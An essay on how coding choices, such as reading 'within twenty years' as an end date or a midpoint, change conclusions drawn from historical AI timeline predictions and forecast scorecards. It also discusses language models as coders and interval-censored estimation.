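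Luu also thought that Arb had recorded predictions where there were none. One entry marked "unambiguously right" is a series of questions about how computers might affect professional sport, including whether the public would lose interest if results became more predictable. Luu would not have included it, because a question can't turn out false.

Whether a prediction counts as right can depend on how a judge reads one phrase. Heinlein wrote that interplanetary travel was waiting "C.O.D.", or cash on delivery. Arb took this to mean travel so cheap and ordinary that consumers could buy it, which makes the prediction wrong. Arb had offered to pay readers for corrections, and a reader who was paid for other corrections disagreed that Heinlein meant commercial travel.

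Arb also rated the difficulty of each prediction from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something no existing trend pointed to. It lowered one of Clarke's predictions to 3, but Karnofsky, its client, considered that prediction more impressive than any of those still rated 4.

### How much is a near miss worth?

The State of AI Report, an annual review of AI research and industry, ends with about ten forecasts for the following year, and the next edition grades them. State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among the 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025. A partial was right in direction but failed a specific condition, such as the size of an event. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partials get half credit.

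| Treatment of partials | All 69 forecasts | 59 made in 2018–2024 | 10 made in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count as misses | 48% | 53% | 20% |
| Give half credit | 57% | 59% | 45% |
| Leave out | 59% | 61% | 40% |
| Count as hits | 67% | 66% | 70% |

How partials are counted matters most for the 2025 forecasts, because half of them were partials. If partials count as misses, 2025 was the worst year on record, but if they count as hits, it was slightly better than the years before it.

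Half credit seems a fair compromise only if graders use the "partial" label consistently. The verdicts in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) suggest that this is difficult even for people grading their own forecasts. One forecast required at least five new start-ups in quantum machine learning. The graders found about four and recorded a partial. Another said that small models would match 90.88% accuracy on an image-recognition test with a tenth of the parameters. The best example missed both targets, reaching 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters, but the graders recorded a hit.

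By the report's definition, that hit should have been a partial. Changing it would lower the strict score to 46% but leave the half-credit score at 57% after rounding, so half credit does reduce the effect of borderline decisions. It also hides differences between partials. A forecast that opposition to data centres would sway certain American elections got a partial because the graders published before the effect on the November 2026 results was known. Judging that forecast later would have been better than giving it half a point.

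### Language models as coders

Language models can now cheaply do much of the slow work of reading hundreds of old texts. In 2026 The Economist used AI to check the predictions in its leaders, the editorials that give the magazine's own view. Grunberg, in *Prediction*, quotes the magazine as writing that its record is good when it is "moderately out-of-consensus" and worse when its predictions are more outlandish. To reproduce that comparison, a coder has to establish both what the magazine said and what the consensus was at the time.

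Editorials also contain many implicit forecasts. In April 2026, by Grunberg's account, The Economist said oil traders were in "la-la land" for thinking the price would fall to $88 by the end of the year. It later admitted its mistake, when Brent crude was just over $70. The original remark implies a price above $88 but doesn't specify how far above. A careless coder, human or machine, could easily record $88 as the magazine's own forecast, when it was the view the magazine was mocking.

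Spicer, of the forecasting organisation Sage, compared language models directly with human coders in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*. He gave the models a newspaper article by Asimov that Arb had already coded. The run he reports in detail used Arb's three verdicts.

- Arb had found 14 predictions in the article, and the model found 15.
- The model's list covered ten of Arb's 14.
- The model and Arb gave the same verdict on seven of those ten.

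Two of the four predictions the model missed were about birth rates, which it may have ruled out because Spicer asked only for predictions related to technology. The other two were about a space station and a return to the Moon, and it may have merged them with similar statements. Human coders also disagree about which statements are relevant and how to split them.

Agreement on seven out of ten is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, so the sample is too small to show much. If both coders used the three verdicts equally often, kappa would be 0.55. Spicer had also adjusted his instructions several times to bring the model's verdicts closer to Arb's, so the figure partly measures how well a model can be prompted to match one set of coders.

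The same model didn't always give the same results. OpenAI's GPT-4o found anywhere from 6 to 17 predictions in the same article, even with settings meant to make its answers repeatable. Its successor o1, which reasons at length before answering, found 12 to 17. Both models are old, and current ones may be more consistent, but any researcher can easily check by running the same text several times. Human coders can be checked by having the same person repeat the work after a few months.

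Results on easy texts may not carry over to hard ones. Gürdal and Torul (2026) compared 15 language models with a panel of leading economists on 885 propositions about economics. The models mostly leaned the same way as the economists, but did worse where the economists disagreed with one another. The study tested economic judgment rather than coding, but if coding follows the same pattern, models will do well on phrases such as "about 2045" and badly on phrases such as "within a generation", where researchers most need a second opinion.

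### When the judge knows the outcome

People who code old forecasts usually know what happened later, and this can change how they read the words. Armstrong warned his judges about this with an invented prophecy, "Two mighty towers will fall". Since September 2001 it has seemed to describe the attacks on New York, but an earlier reader could have taken it to mean that two institutions would decline, or that someone would film Tolkien's *The Two Towers*. He told the judges to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood, and whether that reader could have profited from believing the prediction.

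Hindsight can also make a good forecast look trivial. Readers of the 2013 results argued about whether it was obvious in 1999 that China's economy would keep growing. One pointed out that people had been just as confident about Japan shortly before its growth stopped. Armstrong avoided the problem by telling judges not to mark a prediction down for being obvious. Arb couldn't avoid it, because its scorers rated difficulty and so had to reconstruct what people expected at the time.

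A forecast's wording can move closer to the outcome by the time it is graded. In 2023 the State of AI Report forecast that a large AI company would acquire a firm making chips for running AI models. According to a note on the report's scorecard, the 2024 edition broadened this to "acquires or builds". The graders then counted a hit, citing large companies that were building their own chips and reports that OpenAI's chief executive was raising huge sums, although the original wording required an acquisition.

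Judges can apply the wrong year's facts. Armstrong's volunteers judged Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic had moved most teaching and meetings online. The predictions included both changes, so a judge who went by conditions in 2020 would have marked two false statements true. Armstrong had explicitly asked for verdicts on 2019 to avoid this kind of error.

A language model is in a worse position than a human judge, because its training data probably include the famous forecasts together with many later verdicts on them. Hiding Minsky's name wouldn't help if the model recognises his sentence. A better test is to attribute "within a generation" to an invented speaker and move the statement from 1967 to 2017. If the model codes a generation as 30 years in the original and 20 in the altered version, something other than the phrase is influencing its answer.

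With human coders, it helps to have one person write down the milestone, the year and what would count as success, and another find out what happened. The Kurzweil judges did both jobs, so when two of them disagreed, we can't tell from their answers whether they had read the sentence differently or knew different facts about 2019. A study of how long people expected to wait for AI doesn't require checking whether the forecasts came true, but knowing the outcome can still bias a coder. Everyone who codes Simon's "within twenty years" knows that no such machine existed by 1980, and the midpoint reading, 1970, makes him look ten years more mistaken than the end-date reading does.

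## How the coding choices changed the results

The predicted waits in six well-known statements about thinking machines change greatly depending on whether a coder uses the end or the middle of the period each one names. The table shows each wait in years from the date of the statement, counting a generation as 30 years.

| Statement | Time phrase | End-date reading | Midpoint reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
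| Turing, 1950 | "In about fifty years" | 50 | 50 |
| Simon, 1960 | "Within twenty years" | 20 | 10 |
| Good, 1965 | "Within the twentieth century" | 35 | 17 |
| Minsky, 1967 | "Within a generation" | 30 | 15 |
| McCarthy, 1977 | "Five to 500 years" | 500 | 252 |
| Vinge, 1993 | Between 2005 and 2030 | 37 | 24 |
| **Median** | | **36** | **20.5** |
| **Mean** | | **112** | **61** |

A typical speaker seems to expect AI in about 20 years on the midpoint reading, as in the old joke, and in 36 years on the end-date reading. These figures are an illustration, not an estimate of what early forecasters believed, because the six statements are famous ones rather than a sample, they date several different milestones, and a careful coder would probably not give McCarthy a single year. Leaving him out cuts the means to 23 years on the midpoint reading and 34 on the end-date reading, but the medians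 fall only to 17 and 35.

### From 95 rows to 65

In 2015 AI Impacts reduced the main dataset from 95 dated statements to 65. It removed survey summaries because it thought a survey's median and one person's public statement were too different to treat alike. It also removed duplicates, repeat predictions by the same person less than ten years apart, and rows that didn't seem to be about general AI. It removed a few more because they were collected in a way that would have recorded only early predictions. AI Impacts also added some predictions it knew of, so it must have deleted more than 30. It kept the deleted rows in a separate sheet, most with an explanation.

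| | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Armstrong's dates, original 95 rows | 2040 | 2030 |
| Armstrong's dates, revised 65 rows | 2046 | 2030 |
| minPY, revised rows | 2067 | 2037 |
| maxIY, revised rows | 2067 | 2033 |

The deletions did not change the median of Armstrong's dates but moved the mean six years later. A single statement may account for most of that shift. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, reproduces a chart of the data that, according to its caption, omits one prediction of 3012, made in 2012. If Armstrong dated that row 3012 and included it in both versions, the remaining rows average 2030 in the 95-row version and 2031 in the 65-row version. The mean would then have risen mainly because the outlier's weight in the average grew from one 95th to one 65th.

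The identical means of 2067 for minPY and maxIY don't show agreement either. In a column of about 65 rows, one entry of 3012 raises the mean by about 15 years, and if that row has an entry in both columns, it raises both means. AI Impacts itself called these means "fairly meaningless".

The coding choice affects the medians, 2033 and 2037, much less. The four years between them do not measure the width of a typical speaker's range, because the two columns probably cover different rows. A prediction of "by 2045" fills only minPY, and "not before 2045" fills only maxIY. When AI Impacts compared groups by minPY, it counted 18 predictors from before 2000 and 41 from later, a total of 59, so about six of the 65 rows seem to have no minPY.

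Suppose a dataset has five statements: "about 2030", "about 2040", "by 2060", "by 2100" and "not before 2025". The median minPY is 2050, from four rows, and the median maxIY is 2030, from three. The medians are 20 years apart, although nobody gave a range.

The minPY median of 2037 is also probably later than the speakers believed, because minPY is an upper limit. This affects AI Impacts' finding that surveys give dates roughly ten years later than public statements by similar people. For example, AGI researchers in the dataset had a median minPY of 2033, compared with 2040 in the survey at the 2009 AGI conference. Survey answers are often true medians, so correcting the minPY dates would move the statements earlier and probably widen the gap.

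### Is AI always 15 to 25 years away?

Armstrong and Sotala found that 34 of 95 predictions (36%) put AI 16 to 25 years away: 21 of the 62 from experts and 13 of the 33 from non-experts. They called this weak evidence that experts prefer this distance, which is close enough to make their work seem relevant and far enough that nobody can prove them wrong during their careers.

Some ten-year range has to be the most popular, and people like round numbers, so part of the peak could come from rounding. Whether rounding creates a peak depends on which numbers people round to. Suppose 50 speakers have real expectations spread evenly, one for each wait from 1 to 50 years. Ten of them, or 20%, expect AI in 16 to 25 years.

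- If each names the nearest of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 years, 20% say "twenty", so rounding has changed nothing.
- If each names the nearest of 10, 20 and 50 years, 40% say "twenty", because everyone who expects a wait of 26 to 34 years has joined them.

The real figure of 36% is close to the second case. People do say "within thirty years", so their vocabulary can't be quite that coarse, but there are fewer predictions just past the window. According to *AI timeline predictions*, excluding predictions more than 75 years out, 40% fall 15 to 25 years ahead and 50% fall 15 to 30 years ahead. That leaves only about eight rows for 25 to 30 years ahead, compared with an average of about 17 for each five years between 15 and 25. This drop would appear if people skipped from "twenty-five" to "fifty" when naming a number of years, but also if few people really expected AI in 30 years.

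The coder's reading of "within" decides which of the round phrases fall in the window of 16 to 25 years.

| Phrase | End-date wait | In the window? | Midpoint wait | In the window? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Within ten years" | 10 | No | 5 | No |
| "Within twenty years" | 20 | Yes | 10 | No |
| "Within twenty-five years" | 25 | Yes | 12 | No |
| "Within thirty years" | 30 | No | 15 | No |
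| "Within forty years" | 40 | No | 20 | Yes |
| "Within fifty years" | 50 | No | 25 | Yes |
| "Within a century" | 100 | No | 50 | No |

Armstrong and Sotala's abstract gives the window as 15 to 25 years, which would include "within thirty years" if coded at its midpoint, but their counts start at 16. Each row accounts for about one percentage point of the share. If a dozen of the 34 rows are "within twenty years" or "within twenty-five years" coded as end-dates, coding them at their midpoints instead would cut the share from 36% to 23%. Any "within forty years" or "within fifty years" that moved into the window would raise it again. Armstrong judged these phrases one at a time, so the peak could contain both end-dates and midpoints. Counting the original phrases behind the 34 rows would show how much of the peak depends on his choices.

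The peak could also have arisen because many people named the same calendar year. Anyone who named 2030 between 2005 and 2014 was predicting a wait of 16 to 25 years, and 2030 is the median of Armstrong's dates. This would mean almost the opposite of the joke, since a fixed target gets closer every year. But if everyone had the same year in mind, later predictions would have shorter waits, and AI Impacts found a slight tendency toward longer ones, with a correlation of 0.13 between a prediction's date and its minPY wait. That is fairly good evidence against a single shared target, though most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another and a few very long waits can distort a correlation.

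### Experts, non-experts and the wrong column

The comparison between experts and non-experts has a separate problem, because Armstrong and Sotala apparently mistook a column labelled "expert authority" for a list of experts. AI Impacts reported this in 2016, and they acknowledged it. The column was one of eight recording how each prediction was reached, and it has 62 marked rows, the same as the number of experts in the paper. As a result, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter counted as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, the journalist whose Life article about the robot Shakey quoted Minsky, counted as an expert. AI Impacts thought only about ten of the 95 rows were obviously in the wrong group, but that is enough to make the similarity between 34% and 39% poor evidence about expertise. The combined figure of 36% doesn't depend on the column.

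AI Impacts' own four groups look less alike. The table combines its medians with Armstrong's 2016 recount for the same groups, which used waits to minPY.

| Group | Median minPY, statements since 2000 | Waits of 10–25 years, all statements | Waits over 75 years, all statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
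| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |
| All | 2042 | 36% | 22% |

These groups are small. The percentages are consistent with groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 rows, so the 50% for "others" probably represents four people. Still, the 18-year gap between the two kinds of AI researcher suggests that the results depend on whom a coder counts as an expert. People who choose to work on AGI may do so because they think it is near, and a dataset that counts only them as experts will make experts look optimistic.

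Armstrong concluded from the recount that every group except "others" still favoured 10 to 25 years. This is a weaker result than the paper's, because the window has to be 50% wider to include the same 36% of predictions. The share of predictions more than 75 years out rose from 13% to 22%, mostly because the dataset shrank. Armstrong's original dates put 12 of 95 predictions that far out, and the recount appears to have 13 of 58.

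### Predictions that had already failed

Armstrong and Sotala also looked at the 15 predictions whose dates had passed by 2012. The waits were distributed much like those in the full set, so they thought recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors. Which predictions had failed depends partly on the coding. Vinge's 1993 prediction of "within thirty years" had failed by 2012 if coded by its midpoint, 2008, but not if coded by its end date, 2023.

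AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains that the comparison would be misleading even with perfect coding, because predictions with short timelines fail first. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, a third of speakers said AI was 10 years away, a third said 20 and a third said 30. By the end of 2010, the 10-year predictions from all three dates have failed, but only the 20-year predictions from 1980 and 1990 and the 30-year predictions from 1980 have. The 10-year predictions therefore make up half of the failures but only a third of all predictions.

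If people's habits had stayed the same, the failed predictions should have had shorter waits than the full set. Their waits looked similar, which suggests, if anything, that recent speakers gave fewer long waits than earlier ones. AI Impacts also doubted this, because when it directly compared predictions from before and after 2000, the two distributions were never more than about 15 percentage points apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fifteen failures are probably too few to support either conclusion.

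### Sixty-seven scientists in one row

The early predictions show most clearly how much the results depend on what counts as a row in the dataset. The six individual statements from before 1980 all predicted waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years. AI Impacts put the probability of this happening by chance at 1.6%. But in the 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, which the British AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973, 42% of those who answered expected to wait more than 50 years.

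Armstrong recorded the survey as a single row with the median answer, and AI Impacts removed that row. The table shows how each treatment changes the early group, using the 63 answers that Grace counts.

| Treatment of the 1972 survey | Early forecasts with a wait under 30 years |
| --- | --- |
| Leave it out | 6 of 6 |
| Enter it as one row, at 50 years | 6 of 7 |
| Enter every answer | About 23 of 69 |

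If the survey is counted as a single row, the probability of a result this lopsided rises to 6.3%. With every answer included, most early forecasters expected a longer wait than the typical modern forecaster does.

The last line of the table takes "50 years" literally, which may misrepresent the people who chose it. The survey form apparently had no option between 20 and 50 years, and Grace suggests that some respondents may have expected 35 and rounded up. If everyone who chose 50 years had really meant less than 30, the count would be about 43 of 69, a majority but far from the unanimity of the six individual statements. The 20-year option is also ambiguous. Muehlhauser counts those who chose it as expecting AI in 20 years or less, while AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes almost all the participants as expecting it to take more than 20.

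Reducing the survey to one row also created a false pattern. *AI timeline predictions* reports that nobody before the 1990s predicted a wait of more than 50 years. About 26 people did in 1972, but the median answer was 50 years, so none of them appears on the graph.

The gap between the six statements and the survey may be partly real, because people who expect AI soon have more reason to publish a date. MIRI thought this probably biased the dataset as a whole, and Muehlhauser suggests that early sceptics may have had less motive to write about timing. If so, the six rows could be coded correctly and still misrepresent what researchers believed. It is probably best to keep the 63 answers as separate rows with a shared label and report the early results with and without them, so that one questionnaire doesn't outweigh the individual statements.

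### Twenty-three rows from one interviewer

AI Impacts removed the 1972 survey but kept a rather similar source, a set of interviews about the risks of AI that Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist writer, conducted with researchers and others in 2011 and 2012. These interviews supply 23 of the 65 rows. Muehlhauser was tempted to treat them as a survey because the people answered roughly the same questions at about the same time. AI Impacts placed them somewhere between statements and surveys and used them as both.

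Kruel asked his interviewees for the years by which they gave AI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being developed, so the coder can take the median date directly from the answer. These interviews make up about a third of the dataset and avoid the problems with "within" and "by". Much of the seven-year difference between the Armstrong median of 2030 and the minPY median of 2037 must therefore come from the remaining rows.

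The interview question, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, assumed favourable political and economic conditions and no global catastrophe, so the dates people gave are conditional. On the whole, they would have been later if people had also allowed for wars and collapses. The milestone was also limited to AI about as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, which leaves out much human work.

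The interviews also bear on the idea that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. Among the twenty people who gave full answers, the median 50% date was 2035, which was 23 or 24 years off. Counting the interviews as individual predictions instead of one survey could put many rows in the 15 to 25 year range rather than one. But those rows would all come from one question asked at one time, so they can't show that people in other decades made similar predictions.

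Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts into four groups: 5 by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, 23 from the interviews and 29 others. These add up to 75, so the 29 is probably a slip for 19. He also wrote that the first three groups make up about 70% of the collection, and 46 of 65 is 71%. If a coder removed the interviews, as AI Impacts removed other surveys, 42 forecasts would be left, 18 of them from the circle of futurists. Many of those futurists read the same mailing lists, so their dates are hardly independent.

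### Repeat forecasters and people who said "never"

The choice of predictions has less effect on the test of whether forecasters put AI just inside their own lifetimes. In the comments on *AI timeline predictions*, Sotala reported that 31 of 65 predictions (48%) had AI arriving before the forecaster's expected death. When he kept only each person's earliest prediction, the count was 19 of 46 (41%). In the published paper, 22% of predictions fell within five years of the expected death, compared with 16% in an earlier count of 37 predictions that left out repeats.

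Neither figure suggests that people tend to predict AI for the end of their lives, but the test is rather sensitive to how phrases are coded. Changing "within thirty years" from an end-date to a midpoint moves the prediction by 15 years, three times the margin the test allows. AI Impacts instead correlated age with the predicted wait, which requires no margin. If everyone predicted AI for the year of their own death, each extra year of age would shorten the wait by a year and the correlation would be −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, and recoding a few phrases could hardly turn that into strong support for the theory.

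The largest group of excluded statements is the 162 that gave no timeline. Most of them couldn't be coded as dates under any rule, because they are about how to build AI or what would follow from it. But some are claims that AI is impossible. A median can include these, because "never" is later than every date, but a mean can't. If there were 20 such claims, adding them to the 95 dated rows would move the median from the 48th date in order to the 58th. People were more willing to call AI impossible in the early decades, so adding these claims would probably make early opinion look more divided, much as the 1972 survey does.

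### Estimating from ranges instead of single years

Medical statisticians often work with events whose exact dates they don't know. *Statistical methodologies for evaluation of the rate of persistence of Ebola virus*, for instance, concerns men in Sierra Leone who had survived Ebola but still carried the virus in their semen. If a man tests positive at one visit and negative at a later one, he cleared the virus sometime in between. Statisticians call such data interval-censored.

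A researcher can treat a forecaster's median date in the same way, as a date somewhere between maxIY and minPY. When maxIY is blank, the interval starts at the date of the statement, provided the speaker thought AI hadn't arrived yet. When minPY is blank, the interval has no end.

The statistician Bruce Turnbull devised a standard way to estimate a distribution from such intervals. His method divides the timeline at every point where an interval begins or ends, and gives each piece a weight, the estimated share of people whose true date lies there. The probability of one person's interval is the sum of the weights of the pieces inside it. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities across all people, and the method finds the weights that maximize it.

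The six statements at the start make a small example. In years from the date of each statement, the intervals are:

- Simon: 0 to 20
- Minsky: 0 to 30
- Good: 0 to 35
- Vinge: 12 to 37
- McCarthy: 5 to 500
- Turing: exactly 50

The stretch from 12 to 20 years lies inside every interval except Turing's. Moving weight from there to, say, 25 years would lose Simon without gaining anyone, so the method puts all the weight either between 12 and 20 years or at 50. Let w be the share between 12 and 20. Simon, Minsky, Good and Vinge each have probability w, Turing has 1 − w, and McCarthy has 1 because his range covers both places. The likelihood is therefore

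w⁴ × (1 − w),

which is largest when w is 0.8.

Turnbull's procedure reaches the same answer by repeated averaging. It starts with w at 0.5. Four of the six speakers belong between 12 and 20 years, Turing doesn't, and McCarthy counts as half a speaker there, which gives 4.5 ÷ 6 = 0.75. In the next round, McCarthy counts as 0.75 of a speaker, which gives 0.79, and the round after that gives 0.80.

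If the 80% is spread evenly between 12 and 20 years, the estimated median is 17 years, compared with 36 on the end-date reading and 20.5 on the midpoint reading. Some of the hardest coding decisions also no longer affect the result, such as whether a generation lasts 20 years or 33 and whether McCarthy said 400 or 500.

The 17-year estimate is not a reliable measure of what these six people believed, because with so few statements it depends almost entirely on where Simon's interval happens to overlap with Vinge's. Good, for example, put the machine 24 years ahead when he next gave a date, in 1970.

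The method also assumes that an interval tells us only that the true date lies inside it. *Causal mediation analysis for time-to-event outcomes on the Restricted Mean Survival Time* calls this an important assumption. It is easier to defend in medicine, where a clinic may set the dates of visits in advance, than in forecasting, where people usually choose their own limits. If most people who say "within twenty years" mean "in about twenty years", their true dates bunch at the end of the interval and Turnbull's method will place many of them too early. The method should work better when an interviewer has picked the year. If someone is asked whether AI will exist by 2060 and agrees, her interval is wide because of the question rather than her opinion, and minPY is most misleading in such cases.

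Medical researchers also use simpler methods that closely resemble the two readings of "within". *On Window Mean Survival Time With Interval‐Censored Data* replaces each interval with its right-hand end or its midpoint, and defends this as more practical because ordinary software can then do the rest. But in simulations of 100 patients reported in *Semiparametric accelerated failure time models with time-varying covariates under partly interval censoring*, using midpoints gave an average error of about 0.48 in one estimated effect when 30% of the event times were known exactly, compared with less than 0.01 for a method that kept the intervals. The simulations estimated how various factors influence survival, so the figures don't carry over to forecasts, but they show that midpoint errors don't necessarily cancel out.

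With 65 rows, the extra computing is trivial. Intervals would also let a researcher include the 1972 answers without deciding what "50 years" meant. Of those answers, 27% would become 0 to 20 years, 32% would become 20 to 50 years, and 42% would become 50 years or more.
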